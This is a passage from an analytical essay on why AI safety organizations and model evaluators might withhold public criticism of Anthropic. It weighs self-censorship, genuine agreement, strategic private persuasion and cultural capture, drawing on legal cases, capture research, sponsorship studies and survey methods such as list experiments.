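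A person can also be very worried about AI and still reject the demands of Anthropic's critics. In the autumn of 2026, the essayist Scott Alexander opposed a campaign called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), which urges people at AI companies to quit and warn the public. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly disagrees with him in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, but notes that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause and objects only to those who push SURA alone or above all else. Alexander also wants to keep a fallback plan open. As *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes it, the "good" companies would build dangerous AI as far ahead of the others as they could, use the lead to make it safer, and release it at the last possible moment. The post replies that this amounts to the same thing as the plans of people who openly want to dominate the world with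 AI, since both groups trust themselves with the power.

Alexander's essay shows that people who take the danger seriously can honestly oppose calls for a company to stop, though not how many do. It also raises an awkward question for the agreement view. Alexander published his opinion and received long rebuttals for it. Organizations that think the critics are wrong could do the same, and their silence is slightly surprising if agreement is the usual reason for it. (They may have better things to do. Few organizations issue a notice each time they disagree with an open letter.)

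### Sharing the complaint but refusing the statement

None of the safety organizations missing from the November list seems to have publicly explained its absence. The text gives several possible reasons.

The statement's three sentences contain about seven separate claims, ranging from what Anthropic warns about to why it wants power. Suppose a sympathetic organization has a 90% chance of accepting each claim. If the claims were independent, the chance of it accepting all seven would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The real figure is higher, because an organization that accepts one claim is more likely to accept the next. Even so, an organization could agree with most of the statement and be unable to sign it honestly.

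An organization might, for example, think Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy is much worse than the old one and still consider the word "quietly" unfair. Anthropic announced the new version in February 2026, and Amodei has openly defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. "Self-serving" and "reckless attempt to amass power" describe motives, which an evaluator that tests models has no special ability to judge.

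Organizers can reduce this problem by circulating drafts. When people objected to the wording of another statement, which called for a ban on superintelligence, one commenter said that its organizers should have expected rounds of revision and compromise. The commenter understood that scientific bodies revise their position statements until no signatory has a major objection. In 2023 CAIS organized a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. But compromise also limits criticism, since a sentence that Anthropic's chief executive can sign is unlikely to be very critical of Anthropic.

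Co-signers may also have deterred some organizations from signing. The Center for AI Safety advertised the signatories as a "rare coalition", and their aims differed widely. Signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* include Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go as fast as possible, Thomas Wolf, who co-founded Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI. Hugging Face hosts AI models that anyone can download, which many people in AI safety consider dangerous because nobody can recall them once they are released. A safety organization might fear that its signature would help Anthropic's rivals or that readers would take it as support for these signatories' other aims. The statement also came out one day before Anthropic's shares began trading, so an evaluator that held confidential information about Anthropic's models might reasonably have wanted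 to say nothing that week that could move the share price.

A more general objection is about the quality of criticism. One forum participant found it hard to separate evidence from inference in a long post against Anthropic. The post said, for example, that Anthropic was now about as focused on selling products as OpenAI. Both companies sell products, but the claim could still be false if they divided their staff, computing power or executives' time very differently, and readers couldn't tell whether the writer had checked. The participant wanted a smaller number of solid claims of the form "Anthropic violated clear and desirable standard X", with the wider conclusions kept for later. Otherwise, the participant thought, such posts create a "miasma of distrust" without giving people an agreed set of facts.

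An organization that follows this rule will publish specific findings and avoid verdicts on a company's character, so its record will look the same as that of a timid organization that reports faults but withholds its overall verdict. The rule also has a gap when companies write their own standards. Anthropic replaced such a standard when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, so a later decision to carry on would not be a violation. A critic who thinks the old standard was right has to argue for it and can't point to a documented violation. The participant admitted a related difficulty, which is that demanding so much care places a greater burden on critics.

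Objections to wording, co-signers and timing explain some organizations' absence better than others'. If Dan Hendrycks is right that the groups he spoke to agreed with the statement, its wording didn't stop them from signing. An organization that dislikes someone else's text can also write its own, as Nate Soares did even though he had signed. A group that shares the complaint but objects to each new letter, and never publishes its own, probably has another reason for its silence.

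### Private persuasion

The case for criticizing a company in private depends on several premises. Someone who can change the company's decision must be willing to listen, and a public attack must make that person less willing. The organization must press its point in private. The changes it wins must do more good than publishing the criticism would have done, including what regulators, the public and other companies with the same fault would have learned from it.

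A safety researcher at Google DeepMind has defended much of this view from experience, in a forum argument about whether researchers at AI companies should say on podcasts that they wish the AI race would stop. The researcher thought such remarks would achieve little, since famous scientists were already making them, and that memos and comments on internal channels would do more to change colleagues' minds. The press office tries to limit bad publicity, but other people in the company decide which safety techniques to use or which policies to support, and an insider can learn which of them will listen. The researcher didn't expect a company to fire anyone for an occasional frank remark, but worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers" and stop taking their advice, which the researcher thought had already happened to some extent.

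This is self-censorship as well as strategic silence. Listeners might have misunderstood what the researcher really thought, which the researcher considered a real downside but one worth accepting. The researcher thought people should assume that anyone who represents a large company in public is not fully speaking their mind.

That defence works less well for an evaluator. Listeners can discount what an employee says about an employer, but people read an evaluator's report because they expect an independent judgment. If they had to discount the report too, it would be of little use to them. An outside organization also lacks most of the insider's channels. It can't post on the company's internal message boards, and it may meet only the staff the company has chosen to deal with it.

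Another participant, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, no longer held the researcher's view. This person had come to believe that hardly anyone who worries about bad publicity acts on their own beliefs, because nearly everyone is watching what everyone else does. On this view, private influence in such a setting achieves little in the long run and may strengthen the taboo. The participant recalled being vaguely afraid to speak publicly while at OpenAI, even when nearly indifferent about leaving the company, and in hindsight often couldn't name anything concrete that had been worth fearing. Strategic silence requires a fair estimate of the consequences, and if this experience is common, some people who believe they are being strategic have never made one.

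The two also disagreed about Washington. The former employee thought years of quiet influence there had counted for little once ChatGPT appeared and changed what people could say in public. The DeepMind researcher answered that ChatGPT had changed minds by showing what AI could do, so the episode was not evidence that a few candid people can shift opinion. The researcher seems right about that, but the example doesn't support the case for private persuasion either.

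Amodei's exchange with Calvin is limited evidence against the premise that critics who attack a company publicly lose access to it. Amodei called himself a fan of Calvin's investigative work and wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size "didn't get harshly criticized basically every day". According to Mowshowitz, he agreed that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine items better, including the draft bill and a letter to Congress that the company later walked back. Calvin, a public critic, therefore got the kind of long and substantive answer from the chief executive that many private correspondents would want. The evidence is limited because Amodei mostly conceded points about how Anthropic had handled things, while defending the change to its safety policy, and because replying graciously is much easier for a company than continuing to give a critic access.

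Even the people who privately persuade a company to fix safety problems can easily overrate how much good this does. Suppose an evaluator raises ten concerns a year with a company in private, and each one the company fixes does as much good as 6 months of one employee's safety work. Publishing the most serious of the ten would be worth 10 months but would end the private conversation. If the company fixes four of them, staying silent seems better, because the fixes are worth 4 × 6 = 24 months. But if the company's own staff would have fixed three of the four anyway, the evaluator contributed only 6 months and should have published. The evaluator sees the four fixes but has no direct way of seeing how many it caused.

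Outsiders can't see even the fixes. In one forum discussion, a critic argued that Anthropic's employees had a duty to object if its leaders lobbied against regulation, then added that perhaps they had been objecting all along, in which case they had probably done their duty. Nobody outside the company could tell whether they had. An organization can give the public the same assurance whether it has tried hard to change a company's decisions or has only attended meetings.

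An organization could help readers tell strategic silence from self-censorship by keeping dated copies of its private objections and publishing them after a fixed period, together with the company's answers and the requests the company refused. Readers could then check whether an objection came before the change, and how often the company refused. The company could confirm which changes it would not have made otherwise, though it has a reason to give a discreet partner too much credit. Better still, the organization could set a deadline for going public. Security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw privately, then publish it after a set time, often 90 days, whether or not the maker has fixed it. A deadline also gives the company a reason to act on private objections. If an organization relies on private persuasion but has never gone public after a refusal, others have to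 take it on trust that the company always gave way or that no refusal mattered enough.

### Legal doubts about chilling effects

American courts and scholars have had their own reasons to distrust claims that fear has silenced someone. The leading case is *Laird v. Tatum*, which the Supreme Court decided five to four in 1972. After the riots of 1967, the US Army began collecting information on civilian political activity, partly by sending agents to public meetings. Arlo Tatum and other activists sued, arguing that the programme's existence alone discouraged people from exercising their First Amendment rights. They did not claim that the Army had used the information against them. The Court dismissed the case because a "subjective" chill could not stand in for "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm".

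The ruling settles who may bring a lawsuit. The Court did not rule out that people had been afraid, so the decision can't show that safety organizations speak freely. Its reasoning is still a useful check on the fear view, because a director's unease does not prove that an AI company has done or would do anything. The Court also distinguished Tatum's case from earlier ones in which the government had power to regulate or compel the people who complained. An evaluator resembles those earlier complainants more than Tatum, since the company that reads its reports also decides whether to let it test the next model. Whether this power amounts to a threat of specific harm depends on how companies have treated their critics.

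The plaintiffs' side had also admitted that the plaintiffs were not themselves "cowed and chilled", and the Court said they could not sue on behalf of the millions who supposedly were. Hendrycks has the same problem, because he spoke out freely while reporting that others dared not. A court has good reason to insist on hearing from the injured party, but the rule is obviously flawed as a test of whether a chill exists. Anyone bold enough to complain in public casts doubt on their own fear, and the people who have really been silenced will not come forward.

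In *Speech, Intent, and the Chilling Effect* (2013), the legal scholar Leslie Kendrick questioned the evidence for chilling effects. Some legal rules protect speakers according to their state of mind. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan*, for example, officials can win a libel case only if the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Courts justify such rules by saying that people would otherwise be too frightened to say true things. Kendrick argued that this justification depends on how much lawful speech the threat of liability deters and how much the rule restores, and that courts mostly guess at both. The evidence on both was thin, and other measures, such as limits on damages, might work as well.

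Having little evidence for an effect does not show that the effect is small, especially when measuring it means measuring speech that never took place. Kendrick was also writing about legal liability, and before Jonathon Penney published the Wikipedia study, which did measure a drop in lawful behaviour, though among individual readers. For safety organizations, both of Kendrick's quantities are unknown: how much criticism they hold back, and how much more they would publish if companies promised not to punish it. The claim that their silence is mostly agreement or strategy has the same weakness, since nobody seems to have measured how common each motive is.

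## The view that dependence changes what people believe

In the invented case, the evaluator's director cut a paragraph that the reviewer believed. Suppose instead that the reviewer never writes the paragraph, because after two years of weekly calls with the company's testers, the reviewer has picked up their habit of testing models without web search and no longer finds it odd. The published review is the same, but nobody has withheld a view, so this isn't self-censorship. In a confidential interview, the evaluator's staff would give the same views they published.

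Some observers suspect that much of the field's silence arises because money, friendship and shared work have shaped what safety organizations believe. On this view, the organizations are saying what they think. Perry Link noticed something similar among people who had lived with China's taboos for so long that the taboos seemed natural to them. If these observers are right, a company's promise not to punish critics would achieve little, because the organizations aren't staying silent out of fear.

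### Choosing people who already agree

An opinion can come to dominate a field even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose ten safety organizations are critical of an AI company and ten are sympathetic, and each has ten staff. Donors who like the company pay for the sympathetic organizations to grow by 40% a year, while the critical ones grow by 5%. If new staff share their employer's opinion, after three years the sympathetic organizations employ about 274 people and the critical ones about 116. The share of staff who are sympathetic to the company has risen from 50% to 70%.

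A company can bias a research community by funding earnest researchers whose views already suit it and then leaving them alone. The money helps them publish, publications bring promotion, and their approach gains prestige. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, use the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that when researchers use a variety of methods and the profession rewards merit, industry money can bias a whole community without corrupting anyone in it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to technology companies, including those that make AI.

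Holman and Bruner add that independent funding can make the bias worse unless it comes with further restrictions. This could happen if independent funders reward researchers with the best track records, since the company's money helped build those records.

Employers select people too. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. A 2026 forum post, *Have we already lost part 2 reasons for doom*, estimates that Anthropic employed the largest share of the field's talent in 2024 and now employs more than half. By itself, this hiring should make outside organizations more critical of Anthropic, because the people who like Anthropic best are the most likely to leave and join it.

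Evaluators may also attract a particular kind of person. A critic writes in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* that evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research consistently avoid mentioning extinction, and that this makes them appealing to certain employees and funders. If so, an evaluator's reticence could persist because people uncomfortable with it would apply elsewhere.

### Absorbing an outlook

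In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak (2014) tried to explain why American regulators so often adopted the policies banks wanted in the two decades before the crisis of 2007–2009. Regulators often moved to jobs in finance, which fits the usual idea that captured officials serve an industry for their own gain. But Kwak thought many of them had sincerely come to believe that free financial markets were good for the public. He called the process that helped persuade them "cultural capture", which works through identity, status and relationships rather than through bribes or the merits of an argument.

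People trust members of their own group more, even when membership is decided by chance. In a study of officers training in the Swiss military, participants trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency to a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to a bank regulator's employee, whom he mistook for one of the visitors, and the employee answered, "No, I'm one of you."

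People also tend to adopt the ideas of those with high status, even if the status has nothing to do with the subject. Kwak cites a culture in which people listen more to great turtle hunters than to others. Bankers had wealth, glamour and the support of Nobel laureates, which made their side look impressive to a regulator who couldn't follow the mathematics of a new risk model and had to decide whom to believe.

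Relationships matter because people care about the opinions of those they meet regularly. In one study, supermarket cashiers worked faster when productive colleagues sat behind them and could watch, but not if they rarely shared shifts with those colleagues. In 2009, a blogger attended a meeting with Treasury officials where, according to Kwak, the only material benefit offered was cookies. The blogger came away with more sympathy for the officials and concluded, "I have been corrupted, a little."

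Kwak expects cultural capture to be strongest where regulators resemble the industry's representatives and know them socially, where the industry has high status and a notable social purpose, and where the issues are technically complex. Anthropic and its evaluators seem to meet all these conditions. They recruit from the same movement, Anthropic presents its work as a way to make AI safe, and its staff know things about its models that outsiders can't easily check. But Kwak also contrasts bank regulators with staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose commitment to the environment helps them resist the industries they regulate. Safety researchers may have some of the same resistance, because many people join safety organizations to protect the public from AI, whereas few people became bank regulators to protect customers.

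In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered how the move might affect his beliefs. He worried that the company could be an echo chamber and noted that people are "quite epistemically permeable". He had already published many of his core views on AI, so others could compare his later views with them, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed. But he wouldn't promise not to learn things that moved him closer to his new colleagues' views, because he had no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions.

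In a forum discussion of Carlsmith's decision, an Anthropic employee who owned shares in the company doubted that the shares affected their judgment much. The employee felt more pressure from their social environment, a stable high-status job and the wish not to hurt people's feelings. These are close to the pressures Kwak lists. An evaluator's staff probably feel them less because they don't work at the company, but a rule against taking the company's money wouldn't remove these pressures.

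### A circle of money that nobody designed

In 2026, soon after Transformer described the fortunes that Anthropic's staff might give away, a writer on a forum for effective altruists combined selection and absorption into one argument. The writer called the result "Moloch", a name from Scott Alexander's essay about competition that traps people in outcomes none of them want. The writer admitted that the name fitted poorly because the people involved were mostly cooperating.

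One writer argues that effective altruism drew its followers into AI companies by ranking AI safety among its most important causes. Some of those companies became enormously valuable and made the followers rich. They are now giving money away through channels that the movement built, and some of it will go to organizations that evaluate the companies where they earned it. The writer argues that donors will tend to favour work that is compatible with Anthropic's continued operation over work that implies it should stop. Employees also absorb the company's idea of what AI safety means because their colleagues, friends and grantees all hold it. This feels to them like learning, but an outsider might see their outlook narrowing, and the writer thinks it is hard to tell learning from narrowing.

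None of this requires bad faith. The writer argued that "sincerity is not a firewall against structural capture." The writer considers an organization captured once its funding weakens its ability to produce findings that threaten the funder, even if there is currently nothing to find. An institute that depends on a drug company to pay for its evaluations has this problem even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest. Because this definition is about independence, it could apply to an organization whose opinions are all correct.

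The writer conceded that several things could weaken the effect. Governments were spending more on AI safety, and foundations from outside effective altruism, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, had begun to fund it. Grantmakers might have safeguards that the writer didn't know about, and Anthropic's employees might not give as a bloc. The writer thought the weakest part of the argument was the claim that many separate gifts would add up to capture. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic had hired people who were already believers, which might matter more than any later change in their views, and the writer agreed.

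The writer also predicted what would happen over the next five years if the worry is justified. Money from Anthropic shares would grow to more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits. Funding for organizations that have recommended binding limits on frontier AI would grow more slowly than the field's average. METR's budget would grow more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless METR found substantial government or other non-industry money. The writer would admit to being wrong if non-industry sources supplied more than 50% of the field's funding and organizations produced findings that led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

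Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of safety funding depends on AI companies' share listings, so the first prediction may well come true. But it measures only dependence. Slow growth at METR would be hard to interpret, because METR turns down donations that other evaluators might accept. The funding thresholds also overlap. If Anthropic shares supplied 45% of the money and non-industry sources 52%, the figures would pass both the 40% mark that supports the writer and the 50% mark that counts against them. Most importantly, all three predictions concern budgets, so they could show that donors favour congenial groups but not that anyone's beliefs have changed.

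### Evidence that sponsorship moves conclusions

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, published it. The review reports risk ratios, which divide the share of sponsored studies with some feature by the share of other studies with it.

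| Outcome, sponsored compared with other studies | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 | Not graded in the summary |

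If 50 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that 67 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The figures on harms are too imprecise to show a difference in either direction. The usual checks for weak methods would not have caught the bias, because sponsored studies did no worse on them than other studies and did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment).

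The last row of the table comes closest to evidence about belief. When a study's conclusions fit its results less well, the sponsor may have influenced how the researchers interpreted those results. But Lundh and colleagues counted studies that companies ran themselves along with studies that companies only funded. A company could raise the ratios without changing a researcher's mind by testing products it expects to do well, hiring researchers who already like them, or having its own staff write the conclusions.

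Research on social media is closer to AI safety, because the companies under study control much of the data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. The researchers searched public records for recent funding, collaboration or employment linking the articles' authors to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found ties for 49% of the articles, but readers could have identified a link from the article itself in only 20%. Among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

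A small group of researchers accounted for most of these ties. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any, but almost all of those who wrote six or more of the articles did. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. An AI company might similarly find it easier to support research on how criminals misuse its models than on how its managers decide to release them.

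The researchers could not tell whether the companies had changed scientists' priorities or had supported scientists whose priorities already suited them. They also didn't know whether prominent scientists attracted ties to companies or became prominent because of them. They compared the topics scientists worked on and did not test whether those with ties reached conclusions more favorable to the companies. To separate changes in belief from selection, someone would have to follow the same people before and after they became dependent, and compare them with similar people who did not. A grantmaker could do this fairly cheaply by drawing lots among applicants it rates equally, then comparing what the winners and losers publish about the companies over the next few years.

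### What could count against the view

Someone who believes evaluators are captured can explain almost anything they say. If an evaluator praises Anthropic, the believer can say that dependence has shaped its beliefs, and if the evaluator insists that it is sincere, the believer can reply that captured people would say that too. The forum writer came close to this reasoning in arguing that if the field claims it doesn't need to threaten its most powerful members because they mean well, "that's the answer a captured system would produce." But an uncaptured field whose most powerful members did mean well might give the same answer.

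Critics also use the same money to explain opposite behaviour. The complaint in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) is that Anthropic's allies back organizations that warn about the harms of AI. Others say that Anthropic's money keeps such organizations quiet. Both could be true if the organizations warn loudly about AI in general but criticize Anthropic only mildly. That explanation can at least be tested, because it implies that they criticize Anthropic less than OpenAI for the same conduct.

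Kwak (2013) recalls in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* that the hard part of his original paper was distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that he can't isolate its effect, but offers an email as his best example. James Kidney, a lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission, had wanted the agency to pursue senior executives at Goldman Sachs over a mortgage deal. The head of the team that handled such cases wrote an email that, as Kwak reads it, expressed sympathy for defendants in general as good people who had done one bad thing. Kwak admits he can't judge whether the agency would have won Kidney's broader case. The email shows that sympathy played a part in the decision, but it doesn't show where the sympathy came from.

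Kwak keeps the idea because regulators who guard only against bribery do nothing about the other influences. Sincere belief is harder to change than paid loyalty, since an official who sides with an industry for money will switch sides for a better offer. He suggests recruiting people from more varied backgrounds and appointing internal critics to argue the other side. He also cites an experiment in which people playing plaintiffs and defendants lost their bias towards their own side once they had to list the weaknesses in their case. An evaluator could ask someone with no friends at the company to write the case against its risk report, which would improve the review even if nobody was captured.

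A belief learned from a company can still be true. A reviewer who was taught by the company's engineers to test without web search, for example, may have learned correctly that search hardly changes the score. But the origin of evaluators' beliefs does affect how much an outsider should trust their consensus. If ten evaluators independently conclude that a test is sound, their agreement is strong evidence, but if all ten learned their standards from the company's staff, it is little stronger evidence than one opinion.

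The strongest evidence that dependence hasn't changed beliefs throughout the field is that many people with close ties to Anthropic have turned against it. Nolan reports that prominent figures in AI safety broke with the company before its share offering, although it had long counted the field among its closest allies. Jacob Coxon, a former employee, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. Shared work and friendship evidently don't decide what everyone believes, but these cases can't show how many of the people who kept quiet were influenced.

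Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the charge that companies promote fear of AI for profit by arguing that experts with no company ties are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning and now campaign about its dangers. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a much lower level of existential concern, 3%, but also found no difference between academia and industry.

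This is a good answer to people who think the companies invented the danger, but not to the charge that dependent organizations think too well of a particular company. A professor can fear extinction and have no opinion on whether Anthropic should have dropped its commitment to pause. To test that charge, a survey would have to ask independent experts and dependent organizations to judge the same decision by the company, and nobody seems to have run one.

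Alexander also points out that Dario Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, years before he had an AI company. Dependence can't have caused a belief that someone held before becoming dependent. This test is harder to apply to opinions of Anthropic, because the company has existed only since 2021 and its founders already had friends in the field. But organizations may have said much earlier what any AI company should promise. If one of them called a commitment to pause essential in 2023 and unnecessary after Anthropic dropped it in 2026, it should tell readers what it learned in between.

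## How to tell self-censorship from agreement

A safety organization that censors itself out of fear can publish the same things as one that agrees with an AI company, but the two should behave differently when circumstances change, for example when they can answer anonymously or no longer need the company. Researchers in other fields have built tests on such differences. Most of these tests would be hard to run in AI safety because they need more respondents than the field has or documents that organizations keep private.

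### Public and private preferences

The usual terms for this problem come from the economist Timur Kuran's book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, Kuran defines a private preference as what someone "would express in the absence of social pressures". A public preference is what the person conveys to others, and preference falsification is choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. The director in the invented case only withheld a view by deleting the paragraph on web search. If the director had also called the company's tests thorough while believing they were not, that would have been preference falsification.

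Kuran used the idea to explain why revolutions surprise people. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide their dislike as long as the opposition seems weak. A government can therefore look unshakeable and still lose its support after the opposition appears to grow slightly. Two years later, *Now out of Never* applied this to the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments. By hiding their antipathy, East Europeans had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising.

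Psychologists call a closely related mistake pluralistic ignorance. Most members of a group privately doubt something, but each sees the others going along with it and concludes that the others have no doubts. American college students, for example, tended to believe they were less comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than the average student, which can't be true of most students. Over a semester, the men's attitudes moved towards the norm they had wrongly imagined, while the women's did not.

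Safety organizations could make the same mistake. Thirty directors might each think that a company is behaving recklessly, notice that the other twenty-nine have said nothing, and decide that their own judgment must be unusual. This could happen even if none of them feared the company. Some might eventually come to approve of the company's behavior, as they wrongly believed the others did. Telling the directors what the others think might be enough to correct the mistake, and would be easier than getting a promise from the company. In an experiment on willingness to publish political opinions, people censored themselves less after learning that most others were willing to speak up. A warning about angry reactions had only weak effects.

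### What a missing signature tells an observer

Suppose 20 of 40 organizations agree with a public statement against an AI company and the other 20 disagree. Those that agree sign only 30% of the time, because some are afraid, others dislike the wording and others never get round to it. Those that disagree sign 2% of the time, perhaps as a favour to a friend. On average, 14 of the organizations that agree and 19.6 of those that disagree don't sign. So 14 of the 33.6 organizations that don't sign, or 42%, agree with the statement.

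Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a single organization. An observer who starts out thinking it equally likely to agree or disagree, and then sees that it hasn't signed, should calculate

P(agrees | did not sign) = (0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.42

The missing signature lowers the observer's estimate of the probability of agreement only from 50% to 42%. A signature would have raised it to 94%, because nearly everyone who signs agrees.

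The result depends heavily on how often agreeing organizations sign, which people dispute. If agreeing organizations signed 90% of the time, a missing signature would lower the observer's estimate from 50% to about 9%. Someone who thinks organizations speak freely will assume a high rate and treat missing signatures as strong evidence of disagreement, while someone who thinks fear is common will assume a low rate and learn little from them. Both can therefore read the same list and keep their original view.

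More lists won't necessarily help. If an organization made each decision separately, staying off three statements that it was equally likely to support would lower the estimate from 50% to 27%. But an organization that is afraid of a company will probably stay off all three for the same reason, so the second and third absences add almost no information.

An organization's agreement with a statement also doesn't explain why it didn't sign. Suppose that fear explains 6 of the 14 agreeing organizations that didn't sign, and that the other 8 objected to a phrase or missed the deadline. Then only 6 of the 33.6 missing organizations, about 18%, censored themselves. An observer who assumed that all of them were afraid would be wrong about the other 82%.

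Private assurances should improve the estimate. According to Dan Hendrycks, several groups that didn't sign *The MisAnthropic Statement* privately agreed with it. In the invented example, suppose that 80% of the agreeing non-signers tell the organizer they agree, and 20% of the disagreeing ones say the same out of politeness. A non-signer that says it agrees then has a 74% chance of actually agreeing. If 50% of the disagreeing non-signers say they agree, that chance drops to 53%, which makes the assurance almost useless as evidence.

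People have good reasons to be polite to the organizer of an open letter. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) lists four conditions that must all hold for a question's sensitivity to distort an answer. The respondent must have some person or group in mind, believe that this person or group can find out or guess the answer and prefers a particular one, and expect a bad consequence from giving a different one. When a director talks to the organizer, the company can't hear the conversation, but all four conditions hold for the organizer, who hears the answer, obviously wants agreement, and may be disappointed or offended by a refusal.

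The private answer can therefore be the false one. A director who dislikes conflict might praise the company's safety work to the company and call it a scandal when talking to the organizer. To find out what the director thinks, someone would have to ask in a way that hides the answer from both the company and the organizer.

### Signed and anonymous answers

The most direct way to tell self-censorship from agreement is to ask similar people the same questions, and have some sign their answers while others stay anonymous. If the anonymous answers are harsher, people are withholding criticism when they sign. If the two sets match, the signed answers are probably sincere.

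Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, ran such an experiment in three waves between 2019 and 2023, with 1,699 students at the University of California's Santa Barbara and San Diego campuses. The students rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with political statements on subjects such as reparations for slavery and whether professors should have to give trigger warnings. Braghieri told a randomly chosen group that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers, and reminded them that the university's system held their names. In the last wave, the screen displayed each student's name. Braghieri told the other students that nobody, not even the researchers, would connect their answers to them.

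Students in the public group gave answers slightly closer to the views that were more acceptable on campus. The shift ranged from about 0.1 to 0.3 points on the 0-to-10 scale for the eight sensitive statements that appeared in every wave, and was roughly 0.13 standard deviations on an index of all eight. Answers to placebo questions on topics such as import tariffs and the one-cent coin hardly changed, so publicity didn't simply make students answer everything differently. In a January 2021 draft that used only the first wave of 320 students, Braghieri estimated the shift at 0.24 standard deviations. The estimate fell by almost half when more students took part, which is a reason to distrust a striking result from a small survey.

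Although the average answer changed little, public answers revealed much less about the students than private ones did. Before students in the last wave knew whether their later answers would be public, Braghieri asked them how much of a possible $100 prize they would give to a group that campaigns for transgender women in sport. Private ratings of a statement on the same subject were considerably better than public ratings at predicting who gave money. Across several such comparisons, public statements were 30 to 50% less informative than private ones, according to Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a summary from Braghieri's university.

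Braghieri's explanation is that students differ in how much they care what others think of them. If everyone exaggerated to the same degree, listeners could correct for it, as readers of reference letters do when they discount the usual praise. But when only some people exaggerate, a listener can't tell whether someone who sounds moderate is sincere or is afraid to disagree. Readers of evaluators' reports have the same problem. If all evaluators were equally timid, readers could assume that every report understated its criticism by the same amount. Because some are more timid than others, readers can't tell whether a mild report reflects what the evaluator really thinks.

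Braghieri also asked 656 other students to guess the results. Orlando reports that they tended to take public answers as sincere when nothing drew their attention to social pressure. But students who saw the public answers and had to predict the private ones overestimated the difference. In an earlier version, Braghieri had shown students two worked examples, and those students didn't overestimate it. People who hear that safety organizations are afraid may likewise imagine far more hidden criticism than exists, unless they see a few cases where someone has measured the difference between public and private views.

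An experiment like this on AI safety staff would face several problems. The field is so small that a respondent's job title and the size of their organization might identify them, and people who suspect this will answer the anonymous questions as cautiously as the signed ones. The two sets of answers would then match, and everyone would appear sincere. People may also answer more carelessly or spitefully when they are anonymous, which would make the answers differ even if nobody was afraid to speak openly. Finally, a survey of staff measures individual opinions, so it could miss an organization that is quiet because its director overruled outspoken researchers.

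Sample size is also a problem. With 60 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about ±0.36 standard deviations, nearly three times the shift that Braghieri found, so the experiment could detect only a much larger effect. Such an effect is possible, because an evaluator may think it is risking its next contract, while a student risks only mild disapproval.

### The list experiment

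People who don't trust a promise of anonymity may still answer honestly if the question itself hides their answer. In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. They show the control group J ordinary statements and ask how many are true, but not which ones. The treatment group sees the same J statements plus a sensitive one. Since the groups are alike on average, the ordinary statements should add the same amount to both groups' counts, and any remaining difference comes from the sensitive statement:

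estimated share = average count in treatment group − average count in control group

A survey of safety organizations might use four ordinary statements, such as "We have an office in Europe," "We hired somebody last year," "We have a government contract," and "We publish a newsletter." The sensitive statement would be "We left out a criticism of an AI company because we feared its reaction." If the control group averages 1.9 true statements and the treatment group averages 2.3, the difference of 0.4 means that an estimated 40% of organizations have censored themselves. If only 15% admit it when researchers ask them openly, another 25% are hiding it. A respondent who answers "three" doesn't reveal whether their organization has censored itself.

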